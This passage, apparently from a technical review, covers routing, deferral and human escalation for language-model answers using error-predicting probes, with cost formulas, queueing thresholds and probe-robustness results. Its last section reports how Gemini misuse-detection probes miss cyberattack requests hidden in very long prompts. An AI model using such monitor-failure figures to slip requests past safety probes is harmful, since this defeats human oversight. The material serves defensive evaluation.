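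A gate could therefore use two thresholds, deferring questions with moderate error scores and abstaining on those with the highest. The insurer arrived at this pattern when its reviewers did worse on cases that were hard for the model.

On the maths problems, deferring 56% of them to the large model raised accuracy from 37.2% to 52.8%. Deferring the same number at random gave 43.5%, and using the large model for every problem gave 48.4%. The router could beat the large model because the small model solved 22 problems that the large one didn't.

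That advantage may not carry over to other settings. The small model's answer was the most common of ten samples, while the large model had only one attempt. The large model's accuracy was also suspiciously low compared with the published GSM8K score of 94.4% that Prasad and colleagues cite for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B. The study's limit of 256 tokens per answer may have cut off many solutions. If the large model had been right 94% of the time, the small model could have beaten it on at most 6% of problems, and a router would have been useful mainly for saving money.

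### Controlling for question difficulty

A deferral signal may only detect that a question looks hard. Pishehvar and colleagues test for this by comparing the signal with a score based on difficulty alone. On 96 synthetic arithmetic problems, semantic entropy over ten sampled answers predicted the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations gave 0.839 and 0.830. A few lines of code can compute that product from the question, so sampling the answers added little.

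The GSM8K result holds under this control. The number of calculation steps in the reference solution, used as the measure of difficulty, predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.649, compared with 0.871 for entropy. The difficulty score did worse even though it relied on the reference solution, which a deployed router would not have.

Predicting which questions benefit from deferral needs a different control, because the benefit is greatest at medium difficulty. The researchers scored each question by how often deferral helped on other questions of similar difficulty. On GSM8K, this control had an AUROC of 0.499, no better than guessing, while entropy had 0.734. They recommend reporting both controls and requiring a signal to beat the better one.

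The control also showed why a method that uses less compute failed. Instead of sampling answers, a router can look up whether the large model succeeded on similar questions in the past. This predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.908 on synthetic arithmetic but only 0.518 on GSM8K. On arithmetic, the similarity measure had mostly captured difficulty.

Probes need the same check. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a probe on the small model's hidden states to predict whether deferral would help. The probe and entropy together reached an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.733 for entropy alone. But the test set had only 26 problems, so the increase in the router's accuracy from 57.7% to 61.5% came from one more correct answer. The problems were also synthetic arithmetic, so the probe may have learned little more than how hard each problem was.

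### The cost of deferring

A router can cost more than using the large model for every question. Suppose the small model generates k answers to each question, the router defers a share r of questions, and one answer from the large model costs γ times as much as one from the small model. Measured in small-model answers, the router costs k + rγ per question, and using only the large model costs γ. The router is cheaper only if

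k + rγ < γ, which gives γ > k / (1 − r).

If the router draws ten samples from the small model and defers 56% of questions, it saves compute only when the large model uses at least 23 times as much compute per answer as the small one. Gemma 3 12B is about 12 times the size of Gemma 3 1B. If compute is proportional to size, the router uses 39% more compute than sending every question to the 12B model (16.7 units per question instead of 12, where one unit is one answer from the 1B model).

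Taking fewer samples solves this problem. On GSM8K, five samples (AUROC 0.865) predicted the small model's errors as well as ten (0.862), while three were less accurate (0.791). The table shows some of the resulting routers, from a new set of runs.

| Samples | Signal | Deferred | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Large model only | 100% | 48.4% | 12.0 |
| 3 | Entropy and token probability | 70% | 50.0% | 11.4 |
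| 5 | Entropy and token probability | 40% | 50.8% | 9.8 |
| 5 | Entropy | 55% | 52.0% | 11.6 |
| 10 | Entropy | 55% | 51.2% | 16.6 |

The costs don't include the separate model that compares the meanings of the sampled answers. Real prices also depend on hardware and on how many requests a server processes together, so an operator should measure γ rather than infer it from model size.

A probe needs no extra samples. If it reads the small model's finished answer, then k = 1, and with 56% of questions deferred the large model needs to cost only 2.3 times as much as the small one. If the probe reads only the question, the small model doesn't have to answer the deferred questions at all. Let ε be the cost of processing a question, as a share of the small model's cost for processing and answering it. The router then costs (1 − r) + r(ε + γ), which is less than γ if

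γ > 1 + rε / (1 − r).

With ε = 0.1 and the same deferral rate, the large model needs to cost only 1.13 times as much as the small one. So a less accurate probe could still be the better router because it costs so little to run.

Bhatnagar and colleagues propose a router of this kind in *DRIFT*. The small model starts writing its answer while a detector reads the question's hidden states. If the estimated risk is low, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the system sends the question to a stronger model or a slower method, such as searching for documents before answering. They estimate that the detector adds less delay than generating one token.

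However, the paper gives no results for the small and large models working together. It reports only how accuracy changes when the system rejects questions. For Qwen2.5 7B on trivia, accuracy rises from 85.7% with every question answered to 91.6% at 80% coverage and 95.6% at 60%. But the paper elsewhere reports 56.7% accuracy for the same model and dataset, which conflicts with these figures. From that baseline, even a perfect ranking could reach only 71% at 80% coverage.

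The benefit of such a router would depend on how well the stronger model handles the flagged questions. Suppose the insurer defers its 1,050 flagged questions to a model that corrects half of the 600 wrong answers but gets 2% of the 450 right ones wrong. Customers would then get 709 wrong answers a day instead of 1,000. If the insurer abstained instead, they would get 400, but 1,050 questions would go unanswered. The insurer could also gate the stronger model's answers, but that model would need its own error predictor and threshold.

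A system can also give hard questions more computation on the same model. In the looped model described earlier, a second pass through the layers raised the share of logic questions solved in two attempts from 38% to 84%. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* used a probe to decide which questions should get extra passes. The probe did not outperform 95% of random assignments with the same mix of passes at any of the 19 computation budgets tested. The test had only 50 questions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

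## Escalating to people

Reviewers can handle a limited number of cases, and they also make mistakes. The insurer's gate flags 1,050 answers a day. Suppose the insurer has 15 reviewers who each handle 60 cases a day. Together they clear 900, so the backlog grows by 150 a day. After ten days, 1,500 cases are waiting, and a new case waits more than a day and a half for a reviewer.

Hiring more reviewers would stop the backlog, but some errors would still reach customers. If reviewers see every flagged answer and catch 80% of the wrong ones, they correct 480 of the 600 flagged errors and miss 120. They never see another 400 errors that the gate doesn't flag. Customers therefore still get 520 wrong answers a day, compared with 1,000 without the gate. Lowering the threshold would catch more errors but require many more reviewers. Reducing selective risk to 1% would mean flagging about 4,300 answers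 a day, which would take 72 reviewers.

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) suggests having a stronger model check flagged cases first, so that false alarms don't overload human reviewers. The paper gives no data on how well this works. Any error the stronger model clears will never reach a person.

### Thresholds that follow the queue

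The cost rule described earlier gives every review the same price, but a review also delays the cases behind it. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, include this delay. In their model, the system should escalate a case when

c(s) ≥ R + [V(q + 1) − V(q)],

where s is the case's risk score, c(s) is the expected cost of releasing an answer with that score, R is the labour cost of a review, and V(q) is the expected future cost when q cases are in the queue. The part in brackets is the cost of adding one more case. Wang and Rachev prove that it never falls as the queue grows, so the best threshold rises with the backlog.

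In the insurer's cost example, the system escalated answers with a chance of error between 7.5% and 30%. If each extra escalated case adds $2 in delay costs, that range shrinks to between 10% and 20%. The system then releases the answers between 7.5% and 10% and abstains on those between 20% and 30%. Once the delay costs $3.60 or more per case, escalating is never the cheapest option.

If a safety standard requires people to review more cases than they can clear, no threshold can both meet the standard and keep the queue from growing indefinitely. An insurer with 15 reviewers and a 1% target would be in this position.

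In Wang and Rachev's simulation, raising the threshold at busy times seems to reduce severe errors, despite the obvious objection that it would release more errors. The rate of severe errors was 40.85% with a fixed threshold, 4.65% when the threshold followed the queue, and 2.54% when it also responded to changes in the model's reliability.

However, the fixed threshold was set badly. It left an average of only 0.22 tasks in the queue, including those under review, which implies that it escalated fewer than 3% of tasks while the reviewers were mostly idle. The paper also gives the reviewers' capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but five reviewers who each handle 1.2 can clear only 6. With a capacity of 6 and the paper's costs, a standard queueing formula gives an average cost of about 23 for a fixed threshold of 0.3. The paper reports a higher cost, 26.05, for its optimal policy, so its simulation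 is poor evidence that moving thresholds do better.

The insurer's figures give a fairer comparison. Suppose busy days with 12,000 questions alternate with quiet days with 8,000, the assistant gets 10% of answers wrong on both, and reviewers can clear 900 cases a day. The table uses the same bell-curve assumption.

| Threshold | Flags, busy day | Flags, quiet day | Errors flagged, out of 2,000 | Largest backlog |
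|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, set for the average day | 1,080 | 720 | 1,105 | 180 |
| Fixed, set for the busy day | 900 | 600 | 993 | 0 |
| Moves with the load | 900 | 900 | 1,092 | 0 |

The objection is partly right. On the busy day, the moving threshold releases 604 errors, compared with 537 for the fixed threshold set for the average. But the moving threshold makes up most of the difference on the quiet day, so over both days it flags only 13 fewer errors and leaves no backlog. If the insurer can't tolerate a backlog, the realistic alternative is a fixed threshold set for the busy day, which flags about 100 fewer errors.

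The moving threshold looks worse if errors do more harm on busy days, for example because a storm has caused both the extra questions and urgent claims. The insurer could then cap the threshold, however long the queue gets. This would also limit what an attacker could gain by flooding the queue.

### Errors that nobody grades

Reviewers see only the answers the gate flags. Even if they made no mistakes, the insurer would learn that 600 of the 1,050 flagged answers were wrong, but not that 400 of the released answers were also wrong. It could therefore calculate the gate's precision but not its detection rate or selective risk. This is known as the selective labels problem. Complaints help a little, but only with errors that customers notice.

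The problem can get worse if the operator uses reviewers' grades to update the gate. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that starts with no estimate of how reliable its confidence signal is. The model generates 20 answers to each question, and the system assigns the question to one of 21 confidence levels based on how much the answers agree. The system learns the accuracy at each level only from the questions it sends to experts, and only after the experts have worked through the queue.

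Suppose the model is right half the time at some level of predicted error, but the first three answers that experts grade at that level happen to be right. A system that relies only on the observed accuracy will estimate that the model is always right at that level. It will then stop escalating those questions, so it will never get the grades that would correct the estimate.

Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate of accuracy. If experts have graded n answers at a level and found a share a of them right, the estimate is the smallest b that satisfies

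n · [a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))] ≤ log T + log log T,

where T is the total number of questions the system expects to handle. With 100,000 questions, ten right answers out of ten give an estimate of only 25%, and 100 out of 100 give 87%. The system therefore keeps sending questions to the experts until it has strong evidence that it can stop.

They tested several rules on simulated streams of 100,000 questions. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The table shows results for Qwen3 4B on medical exam questions. The extra penalty is relative to a policy given the true accuracy at every level.

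| Rule | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic estimate | 100 |
| Less pessimistic version | 40 |
| Observed accuracy | 2,237 |
| Agreement between samples treated as accuracy | 2,579 |
| Pessimistic estimate, ignoring the queue | 7,611 |

Results for the rule that relies on observed accuracy depended heavily on chance. With a smaller model on competition maths, its extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658 over 100 runs, and runs with the fewest escalations tended to do worst.

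The study assumes that experts are always right and that the model's accuracy at each level never changes. It uses agreement between samples, not a probe, but an operator could sort a probe's scores into levels and apply the same method.

### Auditing released answers

A simpler remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the answers that the gate released. If one of the insurer's reviewers does this full time, they grade 1,200 answers in 20 working days and find about 54 errors. The estimated selective risk is then 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.3% to 5.7%. That corresponds to between 300 and 510 released errors a day, so the gate's detection rate is between 54% and 67%.

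With the audit, reviewers check 60 fewer flagged answers a day, about 34 of which would be wrong. That is a substantial drawback, but the audit grades can also be used to check the threshold.

The sample has to be random. If the reviewer picks answers that look suspicious, the estimate will be too high. The insurer can sample more heavily near the threshold, where errors are more common, as long as it weights the results. An error found in an answer that had a 1-in-20 chance of selection should count as 20 errors.

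An operator may also want evidence that a certain kind of answer needs no review. To show that the error rate is below q, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends about 3/q audits with no errors. This follows from the earlier calculation for certifying a threshold, since (1 − q)^n falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. In the paper's own test, 140 briefs contained no errors, which by this rule puts the error rate below 2.1%. That bound is somewhat optimistic, because the briefs came from only 20 sets of documents and were not independent.

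Auditors make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that one grade per answer generally can't reveal a model's true accuracy if the graders' own error rates are unknown. If they are known, the operator can correct for them:

true error rate = (share rejected − v) / (u − v),

where u is the share of wrong answers that auditors reject and v is the share of right answers that they reject. If the insurer's auditors reject 80% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, they will reject about 5.5% of released answers, although only 4.5% are wrong. To estimate u and v, the insurer could have several people grade the same answers and ask an expert to settle disagreements.

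### A test in content moderation

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate for content moderation, where a model decides whether a post breaks a policy and escalates doubtful cases. The test used nine models from four families, 1,680 English texts, and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages.

They trained a linear classifier to predict whether each decision was right. Its inputs were token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, and two labels the model could choose instead of "yes" or "no", one for inconclusive evidence and one for an unclear policy. The classifier used no hidden states, so it was not a probe. The labels also help route cases, since a senior reviewer can handle missing evidence, while an unclear policy may need rewriting.

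The table compares this classifier with a simpler gate that used only the gap between the two most likely tokens. The numbers of errors caught follow from the paper's F1 scores and its assumption that reviewers correct every error they see.

| Model and data | Errors in test set | Token gap: escalated | Token gap: errors caught | Classifier: escalated | Classifier: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
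| GPT-4o mini, text | 150 | 331 | 117 | 148 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, text | 150 | 315 | 117 | 227 | 111 |
| GPT-4o mini, video | 45 | 107 | 43 | 80 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, video | 45 | 90 | 30 | 20 | 8 |

On text, the classifier caught nearly as many errors with far fewer reviews. The results on video were mixed. For Gemini, the paper reports lower costs and a drop from 90 escalations to 20, but the number of errors caught also fell, from 30 to 8.

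The paper overstates the savings because it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It adds the cost of each missed error to the total, but also subtracts the cost of an error for each one caught. For GPT-4o mini on text, it reports a cost of $38 with the classifier and $127 with no reviews. The $127 comes from 150 errors, so each costs about $0.85. A review costs about 64% as much, or $0.54, so the 148 reviews alone cost $80. Adding $38 for the 45 missed errors brings the total to about $118, a saving of 7%. By the same calculation, using the token gap costs about $207, which is more than releasing every decision without review.

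The saving is small because reviews are expensive in this example. A review is worth its price only if the decision is more than 64% likely to be wrong, and about 71% of the decisions the classifier escalated were wrong. The classifier's advantage over the token gap is much more convincing than its advantage over having no gate.

### A test on cancer treatment records

Reviewers' past decisions can serve as an error signal. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to read the treatment histories of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They used it to classify whether each change of treatment began a new "line of therapy", which researchers need to know to choose comparable patients for a study. Clinicians had already classified these changes, so the researchers could simulate different ways of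 choosing which patients to review.

Their method groups similar treatment changes and counts how often clinicians have overturned the model's decision in each group. The estimated chance that a decision is wrong is

p = (e + 4π) / (n + 4),

where n is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have reviewed, e is the number they overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how clinicians usually decide that kind of change. If clinicians have overturned 1 of 18 similar decisions and π is 9%, then p is about 6%. A patient with five such decisions has about a 73% chance of having no errors. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest chance first, and the model receives their decisions as examples for later cases.

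The goal was to reduce to 5% the share of all patients who were unreviewed and had at least one error. The results are averages over 100 random subsets of 100 patients each.

| How patients were chosen | Share reviewed to reach 5% |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest self-reported confidence | 62.2% |
| Clinicians' past decisions | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

Using past decisions therefore required 28% less review than using self-reported confidence. The model's confidence scores were not very informative because 96% of them were at least 8 out of 10. Most errors came from a few kinds of treatment change. For example, changes involving high-dose melphalan and a stem cell transplant made up 8.7% of all changes but 34% of the errors.

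In practice, nobody would know when the true error rate had reached 5%. The method's estimate reached 5% only after clinicians had reviewed a median of 56% of patients, when the true rate was already down to 2.1%. An operator who relied on that estimate would need more reviews than the table suggests, but would have stopped safely in this test. With self-reported confidence, the estimate didn't reach 5% until clinicians had reviewed 84% of patients.

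Oni and colleagues tested the method on one disease with one model, using overlapping subsets of the same 136 patients, and assumed that clinicians are always right. They did not compare it with a probe. The method also needs cases that fall into recognisable groups, so it may suit insurance claims better than open-ended questions.

### Whether reviewers correct the model

Escalation improves accuracy only if people do better than the model on the cases they receive. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind fact-checking study in which they did. An AI system and people recruited online each judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and the people's majority vote on 80.6%. The study measured the AI's confidence by the agreement among up to 50 sampled verdicts. On the 280 sentences where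 the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from escalating to people on a broader set of tasks, including expert-level science questions and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% alone and 69.3% with the best routing to people, a difference of about four items out of 952. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of items. The model's confidence was also similar for right and wrong answers, so it was a poor guide to which items to escalate. Xu and colleagues suggest testing activation probes for this purpose. Their participants were not experts, and experts might have corrected more of the model's errors.

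Even capable reviewers may simply accept what the model says. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on this tendency, called automation bias, which leads people to follow wrong advice and overlook problems that a tool doesn't flag. The bias is weaker when people decide before they see the advice. Explanations can make it worse, but they help when they make the answer easy to check.

The information reviewers see alongside a flagged answer therefore matters. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports an image-labelling experiment on cases that the model had deferred to people. Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%. Showing them the model's prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%.

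Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance with none on the low-confidence sentences. Only one significantly improved overall accuracy. It showed people the AI's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict. This raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

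For the insurer, this suggests showing reviewers the relevant policy clause and asking for their own answer before they see the assistant's. These studies did not test whether reviewers benefit from seeing a probe's score. In Jain and colleagues' study, showing a confidence score with the verdict made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

Reviewers also need to know how often the cases they receive are wrong. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with a language model as the reviewer, so the result may not apply to people. Errors appeared in 30% of the drafts. The reviewer looked something up in every review when told the true rate, but looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews when told the rate was 3%.

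The best form of help can change as reviewers gain experience. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, people from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%. Showing them evidence no longer significantly changed their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help.

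## When the inputs or the model change

Suppose the insurer starts selling a new travel policy, and customers ask questions unlike any in the probe's training data. The assistant's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%. The gate now catches 40% of wrong answers instead of 60%, and still flags 5% of right ones. It therefore releases 1,200 wrong answers a day instead of 400, and selective risk rises from 4.5% to 13.6%.

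The insurer's dashboard would show little of this. Flags would rise only from 1,050 to 1,200 a day. Precision would improve from 57% to 67% because errors are more common, so reviewers may think the gate is working better.

### Three kinds of failure

A change in the inputs or the model can make the score worse at ranking wrong answers above right ones. Even if the ranking stays intact, the probabilities can become wrong, or the scores can shift so that the threshold no longer gives the intended rates. The table shows these effects separately, using the same bell-curve assumption as before.

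| Change | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags a day | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 5% | 1,050 | 4.5% |
| Errors double | 60% | 5% | 1,600 | 9.5% |
| Errors double, and every score drops by half a standard deviation | 40% | 1.6% | 930 | 13.2% |
| Errors double, and the score ranks answers less well | 40% | 5% | 1,200 | 13.6% |

If errors double and nothing else changes, the score still ranks answers equally well, but its probabilities are too low. The odds of an error at any score are 2.25 times what they were, so an answer scored at 7.5% is wrong about 15% of the time.

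If every score drops by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, and lowering the threshold by that amount restores the 60% detection rate. If the ranking has worsened, with the AUROC falling from 0.91 to 0.84, catching 60% of errors means flagging about 13% of right answers.

Two thresholds described earlier stopped giving the intended rates on new tasks: the robot-control probe missed its certified targets, and Gao's AgentDojo probe exceeded its false-alarm limit. A change of inputs can also make a probe's probabilities wrong. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) trained a probe on a small model's hidden states to predict which parts of GPT-4o's programs would need fixing, then applied it to 1,200 natural-language answers from a hallucination benchmark. The probe still ranked these answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its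 estimates of correctness were too high.

Platt scaling on labels from the new benchmark improved the probabilities. Gros and Devanbu measured them with the Brier skill score,

skill = 1 − B / (p(1 − p)),

where B is the Brier score and p is the average rate of the predicted outcome. A skill of 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and 1 is perfect. The rescaled probe reached 0.07, so its probabilities were only slightly better than a constant.

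### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

Published results conflict on how well probes transfer, partly because each paper tests a different kind of shift. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, therefore built a shared test, ProbeDrift, and trained more than 2,000 probes on it. The main results cover Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Of the six test datasets, three have short answers (to trivia, science and reading questions) and three have long ones (answers to biomedical questions and two kinds of news summary).

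For each test dataset, the researchers used five kinds of training data, always with 1,800 examples:

1. The same dataset.
2. A mixture of other datasets, some for the same task and some for a different one.
3. One other dataset for the same task.
4. Several datasets for a different task.
5. One dataset for a different task.

They measured performance with the prediction–rejection ratio. Suppose the system removes answers one at a time, starting with the most doubtful, and records the average quality of those that remain. Plotting this quality against the share removed gives a curve. If A is the area under it, the ratio is

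PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random).

It is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random. Unlike AUROC, it can handle partial credit. Here the quality scores came mainly from AlignScore, a model that estimates whether an answer agrees factually with the reference.

The table gives the average ratios for Llama. The first two rows in each group use a small neural network like the one Azaria and Mitchell trained. Sequence probability is the probability the model assigned to its whole answer.

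| Answers and signal | Same dataset | Mixture | One, same task | Several, different task | One, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: probe, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Short: probe, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Short: sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Long: probe, middle layer | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
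| Long: probe, last layer | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Long: sequence probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe beat sequence probability only when its training data came from the same dataset as the test questions. In the shifted short-answer settings, the only method that beat sequence probability for either model was one that combined it with a probe. That method led by 0.02 in one setting for Llama.

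Sequence probability holds steady on ProbeDrift because it needs no training, and ProbeDrift changes the training data while keeping the test questions fixed. The results therefore don't show that sequence probability would work as well on different questions, and an operator would still need to check its threshold.

The single-dataset results also depend on chance. When Stacey and colleagues trained the last-layer probe five times on a different task and tested it on science questions, the ratio averaged −0.02, although the first run had scored −0.33. The negative values in the table probably mean the probe was useless rather than reliably backwards.

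On long answers, every probe dropped to near chance when the training data changed, and sequence probability was no better. Part of the problem may be the grading. When a language model graded the answers instead of AlignScore, the middle-layer probe still had ratios of 0.08 to 0.14 after the change. One of the researchers also compared pairs of news summaries by hand. AlignScore's agreement with these judgments was 0.32 and the model judge's was 0.52, where 1 is full agreement. Both scored 0.80 or more on science and trivia questions. The agreement figures come from only 50 pairs per dataset, but they suggest that the quality scores for long answers were noisy.

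The hidden states still contain information about errors when the task changes. Linear probes did well when the researchers trained and tested them on each dataset separately. But the relationship between hidden states and correctness differs between tasks, so a direction learned on one task may not separate right from wrong answers on another.

### Choices that make a probe more robust

Stacey and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time on three of the datasets. The table gives prediction–rejection ratios averaged over both language models. The shifted column averages the results for the mixture and for several datasets from a different task.

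| Hidden states used | Same dataset | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Middle layer, last token of the question | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Last layer, average over the answer | 0.52 | 0.06 |

Error predictors that average over the answer's tokens and those that use only the last token perform almost equally well on familiar data, so a developer who compares them on ordinary test questions would have little reason to choose the more robust one. The difference should appear if the developer holds out a whole dataset or type of question when choosing the layer and token.

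Training on a model judge's labels also helped slightly on short answers, raising Llama's ratio from 0.52 to 0.56 for the mixture and from 0.35 to 0.36 for a different task. More complex probes did not transfer better, although some linear probes transferred substantially worse than small neural networks. Results were similar with two or four times as much training data, so more examples of the same kind are unlikely to solve the problem.

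### What trained confidence tracks

A predictor may learn different signals for familiar and unfamiliar questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, fine-tuned ten open-weight models, each with a linear probe, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They defined accuracy as the probability that the original model gave to the right option, and consistency as

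consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 1 if the model always chooses the same option and 0 if it chooses at random.

Accuracy and consistency differ most when the model is confidently wrong. If it gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the three others, including the right one, its accuracy is 1% but its consistency is 0.88.

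On arithmetic questions similar to those in training, Qwen3.5 9B's trained confidence correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics absent from training, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine. Across all datasets, confidence moved closer to consistency as questions became less similar to the training data.

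This matters because a probe can help most with confident errors. In Wang's tests on company filings, the probe outperformed output signals by the widest margin on answers that the model gave every time. If ordinary probes behave like these fine-tuned models, that advantage could disappear on unfamiliar questions. The probe would still catch errors that vary between samples, but output confidence can catch those too.

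Yax and colleagues also tried placing the probe in the middle of the network, where it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. This may partly explain why middle-layer probes did better under shift in ProbeDrift, since consistency is the signal that transfers. However, the study covered only multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, and it trained the models along with the probes.

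### Signals that transferred better

Some probes have kept an advantage on new data. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tested whether models could keep track of a list. Each prompt assigned tasks to eight people or things, added some filler, and asked for the task of one of them. A linear probe predicted the right task from the hidden state, and the researchers compared its prediction with the model's answer:

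c = +q if they agree, and −q if they disagree,

where q is the probe's confidence. A strongly negative c means that the model has probably given the wrong task.

Across 16 models, this score's AUROC was 0.079 higher than the model's own confidence. The researchers then froze the probes of six models and changed the vocabulary, the filler style or the amount of filler. The score's advantage over confidence averaged 0.100 and was positive for all six models under each change. With two changes at once, it stayed positive for five.

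The advantage came from comparing the probe's answer with the model's. The probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's confidence. Even on familiar data, the combined score was not clearly better than the entropy of the model's output. The task is also artificial, with one-word answers from a fixed list, so an insurer could use this method only for questions with few possible answers.

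A simple direction in the hidden states can also transfer well. Luo and colleagues compared the direction that the gate in *You Only Pass Once* uses to detect missing evidence with two trained classifiers, one that edits the hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B and one that adjusts its weights. The table shows how often each correctly judged whether the context was sufficient. When prompted to judge this itself, the model was right 71.3% of the time.

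| Method | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Classifier that edits hidden states | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| Classifier that adjusts weights | 91.2% | 68.9% |

The comparison favours the direction somewhat, because only its threshold was adjusted to the new dataset. Luo and colleagues set that threshold at the median score of unlabelled questions, which worked because exactly half were unanswerable. If the insurer did the same, its gate would flag half of all answers. Missing evidence may also look more alike across datasets than wrong answers do.

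Results for code depend on the model and on what changes. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had Qwen3-Coder 30B and gpt-oss-20b write programs and then judge whether each was correct. They trained probes to predict whether a program would pass its tests and whether the model's verdict was right. They also tested probes restricted to a "causal subspace", six dimensions of the hidden state chosen because swapping them between two inputs tends to swap the model's verdicts. The table gives AUROCs for probes trained on one programming language and tested on the same language or another.

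| Prediction and model | Output confidence: same | Output confidence: other | Ordinary probe: same | Ordinary probe: other | Subspace probe: same | Subspace probe: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, Qwen | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| Verdict, gpt-oss | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Program, Qwen | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.861 | 0.810 |
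| Program, gpt-oss | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

The subspace clearly helped only in predicting Qwen's verdicts, and most of that advantage came from identifying which problems Qwen judges badly. Among programs for the same problem, all the trained methods for Qwen had AUROCs of about 0.62.

Probes transferred less well to a new benchmark than to a new language. For Qwen's verdicts, an ordinary probe's score fell from 0.699 on algorithm problems to 0.480 on practical programming tasks, which was worse than guessing and below the 0.552 for output confidence. Predictions of program correctness transferred better between the benchmarks, largely because the probes detected which problems were difficult.

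Gros and Devanbu found a similar limit when they left out one coding dataset at a time. On functions from real software projects, the better of their two probes had a skill of only 0.08 at finding the faulty lines in GPT-4o's code, compared with 0.19 for agreement among sampled programs. Both scores are after rescaling on labels from the new dataset.

### Very long inputs

A probe can fail simply because an input is much longer than its training examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which hid an attack request among large amounts of code. These probes detect misuse rather than wrong answers, but an error predictor that combines scores from many tokens could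 fail in the same way.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest token scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
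| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because it dilutes the signal. A 200-token request makes up a fifth of a 1,000-token prompt but only about 0.02% of a 900,000-token one. Using the highest score avoids this, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm, as each extra step does in an agent task. In one version of the highest-score probe, the false alarm rate rose from 1.1% on short prompts to 82% on long ones.

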